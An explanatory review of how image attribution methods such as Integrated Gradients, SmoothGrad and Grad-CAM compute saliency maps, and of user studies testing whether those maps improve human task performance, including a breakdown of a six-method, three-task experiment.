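# Attribution methods, saliency map quality and human performance: when the choice of method matters

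## How attribution methods turn a model's output into a saliency map

An attribution method scores each part of an input for its influence on a model's output. For images, people usually view the scores as a saliency map, a picture laid over or beside the image that highlights the high-scoring parts. Researchers developed the best-known methods between 2013 and 2020 for image classifiers, the neural networks that sort photographs or scans into categories. These networks have millions of parameters, and nobody can tell from reading them why a network gave an image a particular label. A developer might use a saliency map to check whether a model relies on the background instead of the object, and a doctor might use one to see which part of a scan led to a diagnosis.

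Different methods often produce quite different maps for the same image and the same model. In *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, Yang and Kim (2019) found that the ranking of methods changed from one metric to the next, and concluded that a method's merit depends on the final task. Many papers rank the methods, which assumes that one order holds for every use. In *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, the psychologist Romy Müller (2024) reviewed 68 user studies in which people worked with saliency maps. The maps helped in some studies, made no difference in many and did harm in others. Müller therefore asks whether, and how much, the choice of method affects performance, rather than which method is superior. An answer has to start from what the methods compute, because some of the differences a viewer sees between two maps are fundamental and others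 are little more than differences in resolution.

### What a classifier outputs and what a score means

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers. A colour image of 224×224 pixels, a standard size, has a red, a green and a blue value for every pixel, which makes 150,528 numbers. From these the network computes a class score S_c for each class c that it can recognise, often 1,000 of them, and the class with the highest score is its prediction. A last step called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

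P_c = exp(S_c) / Σₖ exp(Sₖ)

An attribution method explains either a class's raw score or its probability, and the choice matters because the probability also depends on the scores of other classes. The probability of "cat" rises when the cat score rises or the dog score falls. In a photograph with both animals, the dog's pixels can therefore affect the cat probability just by supporting "dog". Kapishnikov, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2019) describe this case in *XRAI*. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) used the raw score in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* to keep other classes out of the calculation.

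The attribution score has two common definitions. Nielsen, Dera and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Explainability*, describe it as a number for each input feature that captures how a change in that feature affects the output. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, define it as each feature's contribution to the output relative to a baseline, an input that represents the absence of signal. For images, the baseline is usually all black. The literature uses "sensitivity", "importance", "relevance" and "contribution" more or less as synonyms, but the effect of a small change in a feature is a different quantity from that feature's share of a total.

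### Methods built on the gradient

The oldest of the methods in wide use is the plain gradient, the derivative of the class score with respect to each input value:

Mᵢ = ∂S_c / ∂xᵢ

To compute it, one runs the image through the network, picks a class, and backpropagates from the class score to the pixels. (Backpropagation also computes the derivatives used to adjust the network's weights during training.) This gives a derivative for each of the 150,528 numbers. Simonyan and colleagues took the absolute value of each derivative and kept the largest of the three colour values, which left one score per pixel. Their justification starts from a linear model, S = w·x + b, in which the size of each weight measures the importance of its pixel. A deep network is far from linear, but a linear function approximates it near any one image, and the gradient gives that function's weights.

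A pixel's gradient measures how much a tiny change in that pixel would move the score, which is not necessarily how much the pixel contributed to the score. Sundararajan and colleagues show this with f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU(z) equals z if z is positive and zero otherwise. The function rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, although the output is 1 only because of x.

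Gradient times input multiplies each derivative by the value of the input:

xᵢ × ∂S_c / ∂xᵢ

Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just A Black Box*, describe the product of the gradient and the input as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input went to zero. In a linear model, it is exactly what a pixel adds to the score. Multiplying by the input also brings the picture itself into the map. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, point out that a sharp edge in the photograph can produce a sharp edge in the map even when the gradient has none there, and that a pixel with the value zero never shows up. If black has the value zero, the map will leave a black ball on a white background blank, even when the classifier recognises the ball correctly.

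Integrated Gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed, deals with the flat regions by collecting gradients along a whole path, from the baseline x′ to the actual image x:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα

F is the output being explained, and α runs from 0 (the baseline, x′) to 1 (the image, x). In practice, one makes a series of pictures that fade in from a black baseline to the full image, computes the gradient for each, averages the gradients and multiplies the average by the difference between image and baseline. The resulting scores add up to F(x) − F(x′), the difference between the outputs for the image and the baseline, a property called completeness.

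The function f = x₁·x₂ shows how these three methods differ. This example uses the point (2, 3), where the output is 6, and the baseline (0, 0).

- The derivative with respect to x₁ is x₂, and the other way round, so the gradient is (3, 2).
- Gradient times input gives 2×3 and 3×2, which is (6, 6).
- For Integrated Gradients the path runs through the points (2α, 3α). The derivative with respect to x₁ along it is 3α, which averages 1.5, and 1.5 times 2 is 3. The derivative with respect to x₂ is 2α, which averages 1, and 1 times 3 is 3. The result is (3, 3).

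The gradient ranks x₁ as more important, while the other two methods rank the inputs equally. All three results are correct. The output reacts more strongly to a small change in x₁, but setting either input to zero removes the whole output of 6, so each input gets a score of 6 when it is removed. Those scores add up to 12 because they count the same output twice. Integrated Gradients splits the 6 equally between the two inputs.

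However, the split depends on the baseline. With (1, 1) instead of (0, 0), Integrated Gradients gives (2, 3) for the same function at the same point, so x₂ now gets more credit than x₁. The split also depends on the method, even among methods that satisfy completeness. Sundararajan and colleagues compare their method with one from economics, by Shapley and Shubik, that averages over every order in which the inputs could change from baseline to final value. For the function min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3), Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to x₁, while the Shapley-Shubik method gives each input half. Both results add up to the output, and Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring either method is somewhat subjective.

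With the usual black baseline for images, the factor (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) is zero wherever the image is black, so the black ball stays blank here too. Kapishnikov and colleagues show a photograph of a black beetle for which the map leaves out the middle of the beetle and highlights bright background instead. The number of steps matters less than the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues find that 20 to 300 steps are enough to come within 5% of the exact integral. With their summation formula, 20 steps give (3.15, 3.15) in the example above, which total 5% too much, and 300 steps give (3.01, 3.01).

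SmoothGrad was a response to another trouble with gradients, which is that maps made from them look noisy. Smilkov and colleagues followed the derivative for a single pixel while they altered an image so slightly that no human could see the change and the network classified every version correctly. The derivative still swung widely. They concluded that the gradient at one exact image means less than a local average, and proposed to compute one:

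SGᵢ = (1/n) × Σ Mᵢ(x + noise)

SmoothGrad makes n copies of the image, adds different random noise to each, computes a gradient map for every copy and averages the maps. In tests on Inception v3, a convolutional classifier, noise of 10% to 20% of the image's value range looked best, and using more than 50 copies made little visible difference. For f = x₁·x₂, the average would again be (3, 2), because the derivatives of that function do not fluctuate. SmoothGrad still measures sensitivity, and one can apply the same averaging to any other gradient-based method.

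Comparisons often include two related methods, Guided Backpropagation and Layer-wise Relevance Propagation. Guided Backpropagation computes the plain gradient but discards negative signals at every ReLU on the backward pass, which produces sharp maps. Layer-wise Relevance Propagation distributes the output backward layer by layer, giving each unit a share in proportion to what it passed forward. According to Nielsen and colleagues, a common version amounts to a slightly modified gradient times input in ReLU networks.

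### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping) does not score pixels. It works on an inner layer of a convolutional network, a network that slides small filters over the image. Each filter produces a feature map, a grid of numbers that are high where the filter's pattern occurs. In early layers the patterns are edges and textures. In late layers they are closer to parts of objects, but the grids have become small. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, chose the last convolutional layer as the best compromise between meaning and spatial detail. With Aᵏ for the k-th feature map and Z for the number of cells in it, the method is:

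αₖ = (1/Z) × Σᵢⱼ ∂S_c / ∂Aᵏᵢⱼ

L = ReLU( Σₖ αₖ Aᵏ )

Grad-CAM gives each feature map a single weight, which is the gradient of the class score averaged over all the map's cells. It multiplies each feature map by its weight, adds the weighted maps cell by cell, and sets negative sums to zero. It then enlarges the resulting grid to the size of the image.

Suppose a layer has only two feature maps of 2×2 cells. The gradients in the first map are 1, 3, 2 and 2, which average 2, and those in the second are 0, −2, −1 and −1, which average −1. The first pattern is therefore evidence for the class, and the second is evidence against it.

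| Cell | First map | Second map | 2 × first − second | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Top right | 0 | 3 | −3 | 0 |
| Bottom left | 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Bottom right | 1 | 4 | −2 | 0 |

The finished map marks the left half of the image, the bottom more strongly than the top. The bottom right cell contains some evidence for the class, but the evidence against it is stronger, so the map shows zero there, just as it would for a patch of empty sky. Selvaraju and colleagues discard the negative values because such regions probably belong to other classes. They report that without this step, the maps sometimes highlight more than the class in question.

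Averaging the gradients also discards the differences between cells. A later variant, HiResCAM, multiplies each cell by its own gradient instead of the average. In the example, this lowers the top left value in the finished map from 2 to 1 and leaves the other three unchanged. The paper that introduced it, *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* (2020), also describes the final steps from scores to picture on a ResNet-34. Both methods rescale the grid to run from 0 to 1, enlarge it to the dimensions of the image and lay it on top.

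### Methods that change the image and watch the output

Everything so far needs access to the inside of the network. Occlusion does not. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, slid a grey square across an image and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. One can write the score of a position p as the drop that the square causes there:

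Oₚ = F(x) − F(x with a grey square at p)

One of their photographs shows a Pomeranian with a ball. When the square covered the dog's face, the probability of "Pomeranian" fell sharply, and the network's answer became "tennis ball" as long as the ball stayed in view.

This is probably the easiest method to explain to someone who will have to use the map, since each score is the result of an experiment that was actually run. But a photograph with a grey square in it is unlike anything in the training data, and Sundararajan and colleagues warn that scores may drop for that reason alone. The size of the square is also arbitrary, and each position needs a separate run of the network. A 16-pixel square that moves in steps of 16 pixels takes 196 runs for a 224×224 image. Selvaraju and colleagues found that Grad-CAM produced maps very similar to occlusion maps with a small fraction of the computation,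 so methods that work very differently can still show a viewer much the same thing.

Three other methods score larger pieces of the image, and all three appear again in the experiments on people. LIME, introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), divides the image into patches of similar pixels, called superpixels, and greys out random selections of them. It then fits a simple linear model to the classifier's outputs and uses that model's weights as the scores. XRAI, from Kapishnikov and colleagues, computes Integrated Gradients scores with both a black and a white baseline, adds them up within each of many overlapping segments, and ranks the segments by attribution per unit of area. Extremal Perturbation, introduced in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks* (Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi, 2019), fixes an area, say 10% of the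 image, and searches for the smooth mask of that size that keeps the class score highest when the rest of the image is blurred.

### Why the maps look different

Grad-CAM maps consist of soft, broad patches, while Integrated Gradients maps consist of scattered dots. Most of this difference comes from the number of scores each method computes. In a typical network from the widely used ResNet family of convolutional networks, the grid shrinks layer by layer from 112×112 to 56×56, 28×28, 14×14 and finally 7×7, as the layer sizes in *MixSKD* (2022) show. Grad-CAM on the last of these layers produces 49 scores for the 50,176 pixels of a 224×224 image, so each score has to cover a block of 32×32 pixels. Interpolation blends the blocks into a smooth map but adds no information. Kapishnikov and colleagues call the smoothness a side effect of the low-resolution layer. On older networks such as VGG,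 the grid is 14×14, so the patches are smaller.

Integrated Gradients gives every pixel its own score, and neighbouring pixels can get very different scores. Suppose a viewer sees only the top 5% of each map, or about 2,500 pixels, as in an illustration in Müller's review. In a map made from a 7×7 grid, those pixels cover an area equal to about two and a half grid cells, while Integrated Gradients can scatter them anywhere in the image.

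| Method | What one score measures | What gets a score | Work per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Sensitivity to a tiny change | Pixel | One gradient |
| Gradient times input | Estimated change if the value went to zero | Pixel | One gradient |
| Integrated Gradients | Share of the difference from the baseline output | Pixel | 20 to 300 gradients |
| SmoothGrad | Average sensitivity over noisy copies | Pixel | About 50 gradients |
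| Grad-CAM | Weighted sum of feature maps, positive part | Cell of a 7×7 or 14×14 grid | One partial gradient |
| Occlusion | Drop in output under a grey square | Position of the square | One run per position |

The second column shows how the methods differ in what they compute, and the third shows how they differ in resolution. Comparisons of methods tend to mix the two, and Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023) argue in *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* that most are unfair for this reason. Grad-CAM normally explains only the last part of the network, from the final feature maps to the class score, whereas Integrated Gradients explains the whole network from the pixels up, which is harder. But either method can be applied at other layers. If Integrated Gradients is applied to the final feature maps, with the earlier layers treated as preprocessing,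 it also produces a coarse grid. Rao and colleagues ran each method at the input, a middle layer and the final layer of two convolutional networks, VGG19 and ResNet-152, and measured how much of the positive attribution fell on the right picture in a grid of four. The apparent differences between some methods nearly disappeared when they were applied at the same layer. Blurring the fine-grained maps afterwards also improved the results of some methods considerably, though how much depended on the network.

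Attribution methods differ in how they treat the sign of the scores as well as in resolution, and enlarging a map cannot remove that difference. When Sundararajan and colleagues applied Integrated Gradients to a network that grades diabetic eye disease, the rims of retinal lesions got positive scores and their interiors negative ones. They inferred that the network relied on the boundary. Grad-CAM would have set the negative sums to zero, and its cells would very probably have been too large to separate rim from interior.

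Methods also differ in how strongly their maps depend on the class being explained. For a photograph of a cat and a dog, Selvaraju and colleagues got nearly identical Guided Backpropagation maps for the two classes, while Grad-CAM highlighted the cat for the cat class and the dog for the dog class.

Applying Grad-CAM to an earlier layer gives a finer map because the grid there is larger, but Selvaraju and colleagues found that the maps became much worse at distinguishing between classes. To add detail, they proposed Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the enlarged Grad-CAM map by a Guided Backpropagation map. *FeatUp* (2024) instead sharpens the feature maps before computing a class activation map, on the grounds that the usual low-resolution grids cannot resolve small objects.

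Selvaraju and colleagues illustrate the limits of the coarse map with a picture that a network labels "tiger cat". Grad-CAM clearly shows where the cat is, but not why the network chose this kind of cat over another, because the stripes are too fine for the grid. The coarse map is enough for someone who needs to know whether the model used the cat or the sofa, but it may not be enough for someone who has to tell two breeds apart.

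### Methods for vision transformers and vision-language models

Most experiments with human participants used convolutional classifiers, and the methods above are still standard material. *Introduction to Computer Vision*, a textbook from September 2026, introduces the subject with the plain gradient and Grad-CAM. Many newer models, however, are vision transformers, which cut the image into square patches and process them as a sequence. Pixel gradients and methods that need only outputs, such as occlusion and LIME, work on these models unchanged. Grad-CAM can use the patches in place of feature maps, but the grid is again coarse. For a 224×224 image, a transformer with 16-pixel patches has 14×14 positions, and one with 32-pixel patches has 7×7.

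Vision-language models give attribution methods a different output to explain. CLIP, a 2021 model still in wide use, has no fixed list of classes. It turns an image and a text into two lists of numbers and measures how similar the lists are. If a user types "snake", the attribution method explains the similarity between that word and the painting instead of a class score.

Schneider (2026), in *On the Explainability of Vision–Language Models in Art History*, compared seven methods on CLIP that are fairly representative of current practice. Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++, LayerCAM and LeGrad use gradients. Grad-CAM++ changes Grad-CAM's weights to handle several instances of an object, LayerCAM draws on intermediate layers for finer maps, and Schneider applied LeGrad to the last attention layer. Instead of using gradients, ScoreCAM and gScoreCAM weight each feature map by masking the image and measuring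 the effect on the score. CLIP Surgery, published in 2025, alters the model's computation while it processes the image, to get cleaner maps. LeGrad ran on a transformer version of CLIP and the other six on a ResNet version, so any difference between LeGrad and the rest may be partly due to the model.

Schneider left attention maps, the most obvious choice for a transformer, out of the list because earlier work had found that attention weights correlate only weakly with what matters for the decision. The model uses these weights to combine information from different patches.

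In the same comparison, the ranking of methods also depended on object size for ArtDL, a collection of paintings with saints and their attributes. Schneider measured how often a box around the highlighted region overlapped sufficiently with the object's true position, which tests the maps rather than people. ScoreCAM beat Grad-CAM overall, by 36% to 27%, and on large objects, by 65% to 28%. But Grad-CAM led by 11% to 7% on small objects and by 39% to 31% on medium-sized ones.

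## What counts as human performance, and what a map must be compared with

A map that locates an object well does not necessarily help people work better. Human performance means what people achieve on a task, such as how many answers they get right, how long they take or how many faults they find in a model. Müller included studies that measured such results and excluded those that only asked people how much they trusted the AI or which map they preferred. Accuracy was the most common measure, used in 77.9% of the studies, while 14.7% recorded solution times and 13.2% recorded how often people agreed with the AI.

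Agreement with an AI is an awkward measure of human performance, because following the AI is only a good idea when it is right. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, call reliance appropriate when people accept correct advice and reject incorrect advice. Accepting incorrect advice is overreliance, and rejecting correct advice is under-reliance. If an AI is right about 80 of 100 images, someone who accepts every answer scores 80%, perhaps more than they would alone, without distinguishing correct answers from incorrect ones. Researchers can only see this if they report accuracy separately for the images the AI got right and those it got wrong. A questionnaire about trust is even less informative. As Raees and Papangelis point out, people may trust a system because it tends to agree with them, or distrust it and have to rely on it anyway.

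### Why people can prefer the explanation that helps them less

Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) showed in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* how much ratings and performance can differ. Their AI was simulated and its explanations were not saliency maps, but the simple design makes the problem clear. Participants looked at 24 plates of food and decided whether fat made up more than a certain percentage of the nutrients. The AI gave the right answer for three quarters of the plates. One kind of explanation showed four other plates that the AI had classed as similar, and the other listed the main ingredients that the AI had recognised. Each of the 65 participants saw one kind for half of the plates and the other kind for the rest.

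Most participants (63%) preferred the AI with the ingredient lists, and 65% trusted it more. When the AI was right, the type of explanation made no significant difference to accuracy (81% with the lists, 78% with the similar plates). When the AI was wrong, however, people answered correctly only 48% of the time with the lists, compared with 63% with the similar plates.

In a separate experiment, 183 people saw the same plates but had to predict what the AI would answer. Of these, 62% preferred the similar plates, and accuracy was 64% with either explanation. Anyone who had run only this experiment would have concluded that the explanations were equally useful and that users preferred the similar plates, but neither conclusion holds for people who have to judge the food.

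Buçinca and colleagues attribute this to mental effort. Predicting the AI's answer requires studying the explanation, but someone judging a plate can skip the explanation and take the advice. Participants in the prediction experiment found the ingredient lists slightly more demanding, at 2.94 against 2.79 on a five-point scale. People who were free to avoid that work may have done so, and a list that looks demanding may also make the AI seem more competent. This is plausible but unproven, since the researchers asked about mental demand only in the prediction experiment. They also had 11 people judge the plates while thinking aloud, and 8 of them preferred the similar plates, as in the prediction experiment. Having to talk about the explanations may have made them pay attention, though 11 people are too few to confirm this.

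### Tasks about the model and tasks about the image

In an AI-focused task, people work out something about the model, such as what it will answer, whether its answer is right or whether it relies on the wrong evidence. In an image-focused task, they decide something about the image with the AI's help, such as which bird it shows or whether a bone is broken. Of the 68 studies in Müller's review, 37 used AI-focused tasks, 27 used image-focused tasks and 4 used both.

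Buçinca and colleagues call predicting the AI's answer a "proxy task" and warn against treating it as a substitute for real decisions. The warning is justified if the map is meant for a doctor. But developers and safety assessors need to find out what a model is doing, which is why Müller kept the AI-focused studies. Applying a result from one kind of task to the other is a mistake.

Even two tasks with the same instructions can be very different. Müller therefore separates the assignment, which is what the participants are told to do, from the cognitive requirement, which is what the task demands of the mind. Three experiments that Colin and colleagues published in 2022 illustrate the distinction. The assignment was always to predict the model's answer:

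- In the first experiment, participants had to notice that the model was biased.
- In the second, they had to learn how the model told two very similar kinds of leaves apart.
- In the third, they had to understand why the model kept confusing two similar species of fox.

Saliency maps helped in the bias and leaf studies but not in the fox study. A review that sorted studies by assignment alone would have grouped all three under "predicting the AI" and reported a mixed result. Müller's explanation is that maps help when a task depends on knowing which parts of the image the model uses.

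These categories involve some judgement. Müller notes that deciding whether a word fits a piece of an image counted as image-focused, while accepting or rejecting an AI's label for an image counted as AI-focused, although the two tasks have the same structure. Cognitive requirements are harder to identify, because papers rarely state them and a reviewer must infer them from the experiment's description. A reviewer who already knows the results could easily find a requirement that fits them. The three experiments by Colin and colleagues are more convincing in this respect than a comparison of unrelated studies, because the same team set the same task each time.

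### What each comparison isolates

To say that a map helps is to say that people do better with it than without it. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) defines the behavioural value of an explanation in just this way, as a difference in average accuracy:

value = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it

The definition is simple, but "without it" can mean several things, and each choice answers a different question.

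| People with the map do better than... | What this shows |
|---|---|
| people with no help | The AI's answer and the map are useful together |
| people with the AI's answer but no map | The map adds something to the answer |
| people with a map unrelated to the model | Information about the model matters, beyond having some area highlighted |
| people with another method's map | One method works better than the other, though neither need be useful |
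| chance | People can get at least some information from the map |
| the AI alone | The person and the AI together beat the AI |

The food experiment shows how much the choice of comparison matters. People were right 46% of the time without help, 68% with the AI's answer, and 74% with the answer and an explanation. The answer and explanation together raised accuracy by 28 percentage points over no help, but 22 of those points came from the answer and only 6 from the explanation. Since the AI was right 75% of the time, people with explanations did no better than if they had accepted every answer. A 2026 meta-analysis of many kinds of explanation by Haag, *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, found a similar imbalance, with a gain of 0.52 standard deviations over no help and 0.09 over the AI's answer alone.

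If the task is to predict the AI's answer, researchers cannot show that answer first, so the natural baseline is the same image without a map.

Any highlighted area may change how people look at an image, so a map unrelated to the model is a useful control. Some researchers use maps of visually conspicuous areas for this purpose. According to Müller, people predicting a model's behavior did worse with such maps than with none, so the real maps conveyed something about the model. In a study where people classified the images themselves, real maps helped no more than maps of conspicuous areas.

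Chance is the weakest comparison. In one experiment that Müller describes, participants chose between four classes, each with its own saliency map. The researchers had replaced the class names with labels like "class 1", so participants could tell the options apart only by their maps. Beating chance under these conditions shows that the maps contained some information, but not that they would help anyone who can read the names.

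The comparison with the AI alone matters most when the AI could make the decision itself. In the studies Müller reviewed, people with maps usually did no better than the AI. In the few cases where they did, the maps were hard to credit, because people without maps, or with deliberately uninformative ones, improved by similar amounts.

### A lung CT study with several explanations

Müller had to exclude several studies on finding targets in images because they did not separate the benefit of the map from the benefit of the AI. A recent study on lung cancer has the same problem. In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*, Nady, Salem and colleagues (2026) trained a network to sort CT images into cancer and non-cancer. Three radiologists then read 912 images twice, first without help and then with a Grad-CAM map next to each scan. Their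 accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9%, so errors fell from about 30 to about one, and they needed roughly 25% less time. Nady and colleagues credit Grad-CAM with both improvements.

But the radiologists always saw the maps second, after they had already read every image once. People tend to read familiar images faster and may correct a mistake on a second look. Makin and Orban de Xivry (2019) list this problem first in *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for*. They write that a before-and-after design needs a control because repeating a task can change the result even if nothing else happens in between. Nady and colleagues describe no second reading without maps, no reversed order for some of the images and no waiting period between the readings. Haag excluded studies that gave the same people several kinds of support, because of such learning and carryover effects.

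The effect of the map is also hard to separate from the effect of the AI's own advice. Nady and colleagues describe a tool that put each scan next to its heatmap, but do not specify whether it also displayed the network's label. Even without a label, a bright patch over a nodule can suggest that the network classified the scan as cancerous. On a held-out test set, also of 912 images, the network alone missed seven cancers and raised no false alarms, for a reported accuracy of 99.5% (seven errors in 912 images is closer to 99.2%). If the radiologists read these images or similar ones, adopting the network's answer would have given them most of the improvement.

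Suppose, for illustration, that a second reading without help would have brought the radiologists to 97.5%, and that seeing the network's label without a map would have brought them to 99.8%. The map would then account for only 0.1 points of the 3.2-point gain. If neither the repetition nor the label had any effect, the map would account for all 3.2 points. The published figures are consistent with both possibilities. To distinguish them, the study would have needed at least a second reading without help and one with the label alone, with images randomly assigned to these conditions.

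The number of images makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The 912 test images came from only 24 patients, with 38 images each. A radiologist who recognises a tumour in one image will probably recognise it in the next, so the images are not 912 independent cases. Makin and Orban de Xivry call treating them as independent "inflating the units of analysis", and advise that conclusions about a group should rest on the number of people tested, which here is three.

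The maps may still have been useful, but the study does not show how useful they were. It also cannot show whether Grad-CAM was the right choice, because it tested no other method. Another method could hardly have shown an advantage anyway, since 99.9% leaves almost no room for improvement.

### When the better method depends on the task

A method-by-task interaction exists when the difference between two methods changes in size or direction from one task to another. The following accuracies are invented:

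| | Spotting a biased model | Naming a bird |
|---|---|---|
| Method A | 80% | 60% |
| Method B | 65% | 70% |
| A minus B | +15 points | −10 points |

To measure the interaction, one subtracts one difference from the other:

(80 − 65) − (60 − 70) = 15 − (−10) = 25 points

Averaged over both tasks, method A scores 70% and method B 67.5%. Ranking them by these averages would put A slightly ahead, which would mislead anyone choosing a method for naming birds.

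If the scores for birds had been 60% for A and 45% for B, the difference would have been 15 points in both tasks. Naming birds would be harder, but there would be no interaction, and A would be the better choice for both tasks. With 60% and 55%, A would lead by 15 points in one task and by 5 in the other. That is an interaction of 10 points, but users would have reason to switch methods only if the order reversed. The interaction might also be weak evidence about the methods, because differences also shrink when a task is so easy that everybody scores close to 100%, or so hard that everybody guesses.

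Researchers often infer an interaction without testing for one. They compare two methods in task A and find a statistically significant difference, which by the usual convention means that chance alone would produce one at least as large less than 5% of the time. They find no significant difference in task B, and conclude that the choice of method matters in A but not in B. This does not follow. Suppose that method 1 beats method 2 by 10 points in task A and by 6 points in task B, that different people did the two tasks, and that each difference has a standard error of 4 points:

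| | Difference | Standard error | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task A | 10 points | 4.0 | 0.01 |
| Task B | 6 points | 4.0 | 0.13 |
| A minus B (the interaction) | 4 points | 5.7 | 0.48 |

The first result is significant and the second is not, but the two hardly differ. The interaction has a larger standard error than either result because it combines the uncertainty of both (√(4² + 4²) ≈ 5.7). Its 95% confidence interval runs from about −7 to +15 points, so the methods might differ by the same amount in both tasks, or by much more in task A. Garofalo, Giovagnoli and colleagues (2022), in *Interaction effect*, add that the result in task B also does not show that the methods are equally good there. A p-value above 0.05 means only that the study did not find a clear difference.

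Experienced researchers make this mistake too. *Estimation for Better Inference in Neuroscience* describes a well-known experiment in which the hormone oxytocin had a significant effect on how much money people handed over in a trust game (p = 0.04) but not in a game that involved only risk (p = 0.98). The researchers concluded that oxytocin specifically affects trust, without testing whether the two effects differed.

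### Counting results across 68 studies

Müller found the 68 studies by searching four databases in February 2024 and following up references. They appeared in 52 publications between 2016 and 2024, and all used real models and real attribution methods. Grad-CAM was the most common method, used in 57.4% of the studies, and ResNet was the most common model family. At least 61.8% of the studies tested laypeople, and 69.1% used pictures that laypeople can easily classify. Müller did not exclude studies for poor methodology. Only 52.9% reported any statistical analysis of human performance, including those that mentioned significance without giving figures.

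| Comparison | Studies | Outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Map against no map | 47 | 26 found benefits, 33 null effects, 14 costs |
| Several versions of saliency maps | 38 | 18 found differences, 9 found none, 11 did not compare them |
| Standard map against an extended map or another type of explanation | 25 | Standard map better in 4, worse in 19, mixed or no difference in 2 |

The outcomes in the first row add up to more than 47 because one study can report several. For example, a study in which maps helped with most images but did harm in one condition counts as both a benefit and a harm. Müller cautions that researchers often design studies like those in the last row to show off a new method, so that row may be less decisive than it looks.

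In the second row, 18 of the 27 studies that compared versions found a difference. This doesn't show how often the choice of method matters, because a "version" can also be the same method's map with a different design or of lower quality. Müller also counted which factors changed the results within individual studies. The type of explanation was the most common, with an influence in 52.9% of all studies, compared with 20.6% for the AI's accuracy. But the count for type of explanation includes comparisons between saliency maps and entirely different explanations.

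Such counts exaggerate the importance of the method for several other reasons. Researchers varied the explanation in 79.4% of the studies, far more often than any other factor, so it had many more opportunities to show an effect. Some tested more than two methods, and each additional comparison adds another chance of a false positive. With ten independent comparisons at the 5% level, the probability of at least one false positive is about 40% even if all the methods are equally good. Where researchers ran no statistical tests, a "difference" may just be two unequal averages. A difference in one condition also counts as much as a difference in all of them.

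A small study may also miss a real difference, so the nine studies that found no difference do not prove that the methods were equivalent.

These counts hardly show the influence of the task, because few of the studies used more than one task. Müller found it only by comparing studies. Such comparisons reveal patterns no single experiment could show, but studies with different tasks usually also differ in their images, models and participants, any of which could explain the patterns. A direct test of a method-by-task interaction needs at least two methods and two tasks, with everything else held as constant as possible.

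## Six methods tested in three tasks: how the ranking changes

*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, by Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021, final version 2022), reports the experiment closest to such a test. It compares six attribution methods in the bias, leaf and fox tasks described earlier. Grad-CAM had the highest score in the bias task and the lowest in the fox task. The ranking clearly changed, but it is much less clear that the difference in task caused the change.

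### How the experiment worked

Participants had to learn to predict a classifier's outputs. In each of three sessions, they studied five images, each shown with the classifier's output and, in most groups, a saliency map. They then saw seven new images without maps and predicted which of two classes the classifier would assign to each. The five training examples stayed available during the test, so nobody had to memorise them.

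Colin and colleagues left the maps out of the test because a map can reveal the answer. If a method encoded the predicted class in its map, participants could score 100% without learning anything about the model. The researchers also never told participants the true class, since the task was to predict the classifier's answer, right or wrong.

Each task had eight groups of about 30 people, and each person was in only one group. Six groups saw maps from Grad-CAM, Occlusion, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients, gradient times input, or the plain gradient (which the paper calls Saliency). The seventh group saw no maps and provided the baseline, and the eighth saw unrelated maps of visually conspicuous areas as a control.

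The 1,150 participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, and earned $1.40 for five to eight minutes of work. The analysis covers the 723 people, about 240 per task, who passed a practice round, a quiz about the instructions and a check question in every session.

The tasks used different classifiers:

- For huskies and wolves, the classifier was InceptionV1, a convolutional network trained on a biased set of photographs. It relied on the background, such as snow or grass, instead of the animal.
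- For leaves, a classifier distinguished two plant families, Betulaceae and Celastraceae, that people cannot tell apart by leaf shape. It seemed to use the veins or the edge of the leaf.
- For foxes, the classifier was a standard ResNet-50, which often confuses kit foxes with red foxes.

In the husky and fox tasks, the classifier was wrong about half of the images shown, so someone who recognised every animal correctly but ignored how the classifier behaves would score about 50%.

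The measure of success is called Utility-K, where K is the number of training images a person has studied so far (5, 10 or 15):

Utility-K = accuracy after K training images with maps ÷ accuracy after K training images without maps

After five husky and wolf images, people with Grad-CAM maps predicted 77.6% of the answers and people without maps 55.7%, so Utility-5, the ratio of the two, is 1.39. A value of 1 means the maps made no difference. Colin and colleagues define overall utility as the area under the curve of these values, but the published figures almost exactly match a simpler calculation, which divides average accuracy over the three sessions by the baseline group's average. For Grad-CAM that is 82.5 ÷ 61.6 = 1.34.

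### What people learned from each method

An asterisk marks methods that did significantly better than no maps.

| | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.34* | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22* | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20* | 1.13* | 0.93 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11* | 0.98 |
| Plain gradient | 1.06 | 1.13* | 1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
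| Unrelated map | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| *Accuracy without maps* | *61.6%* | *75.2%* | *59.9%* |

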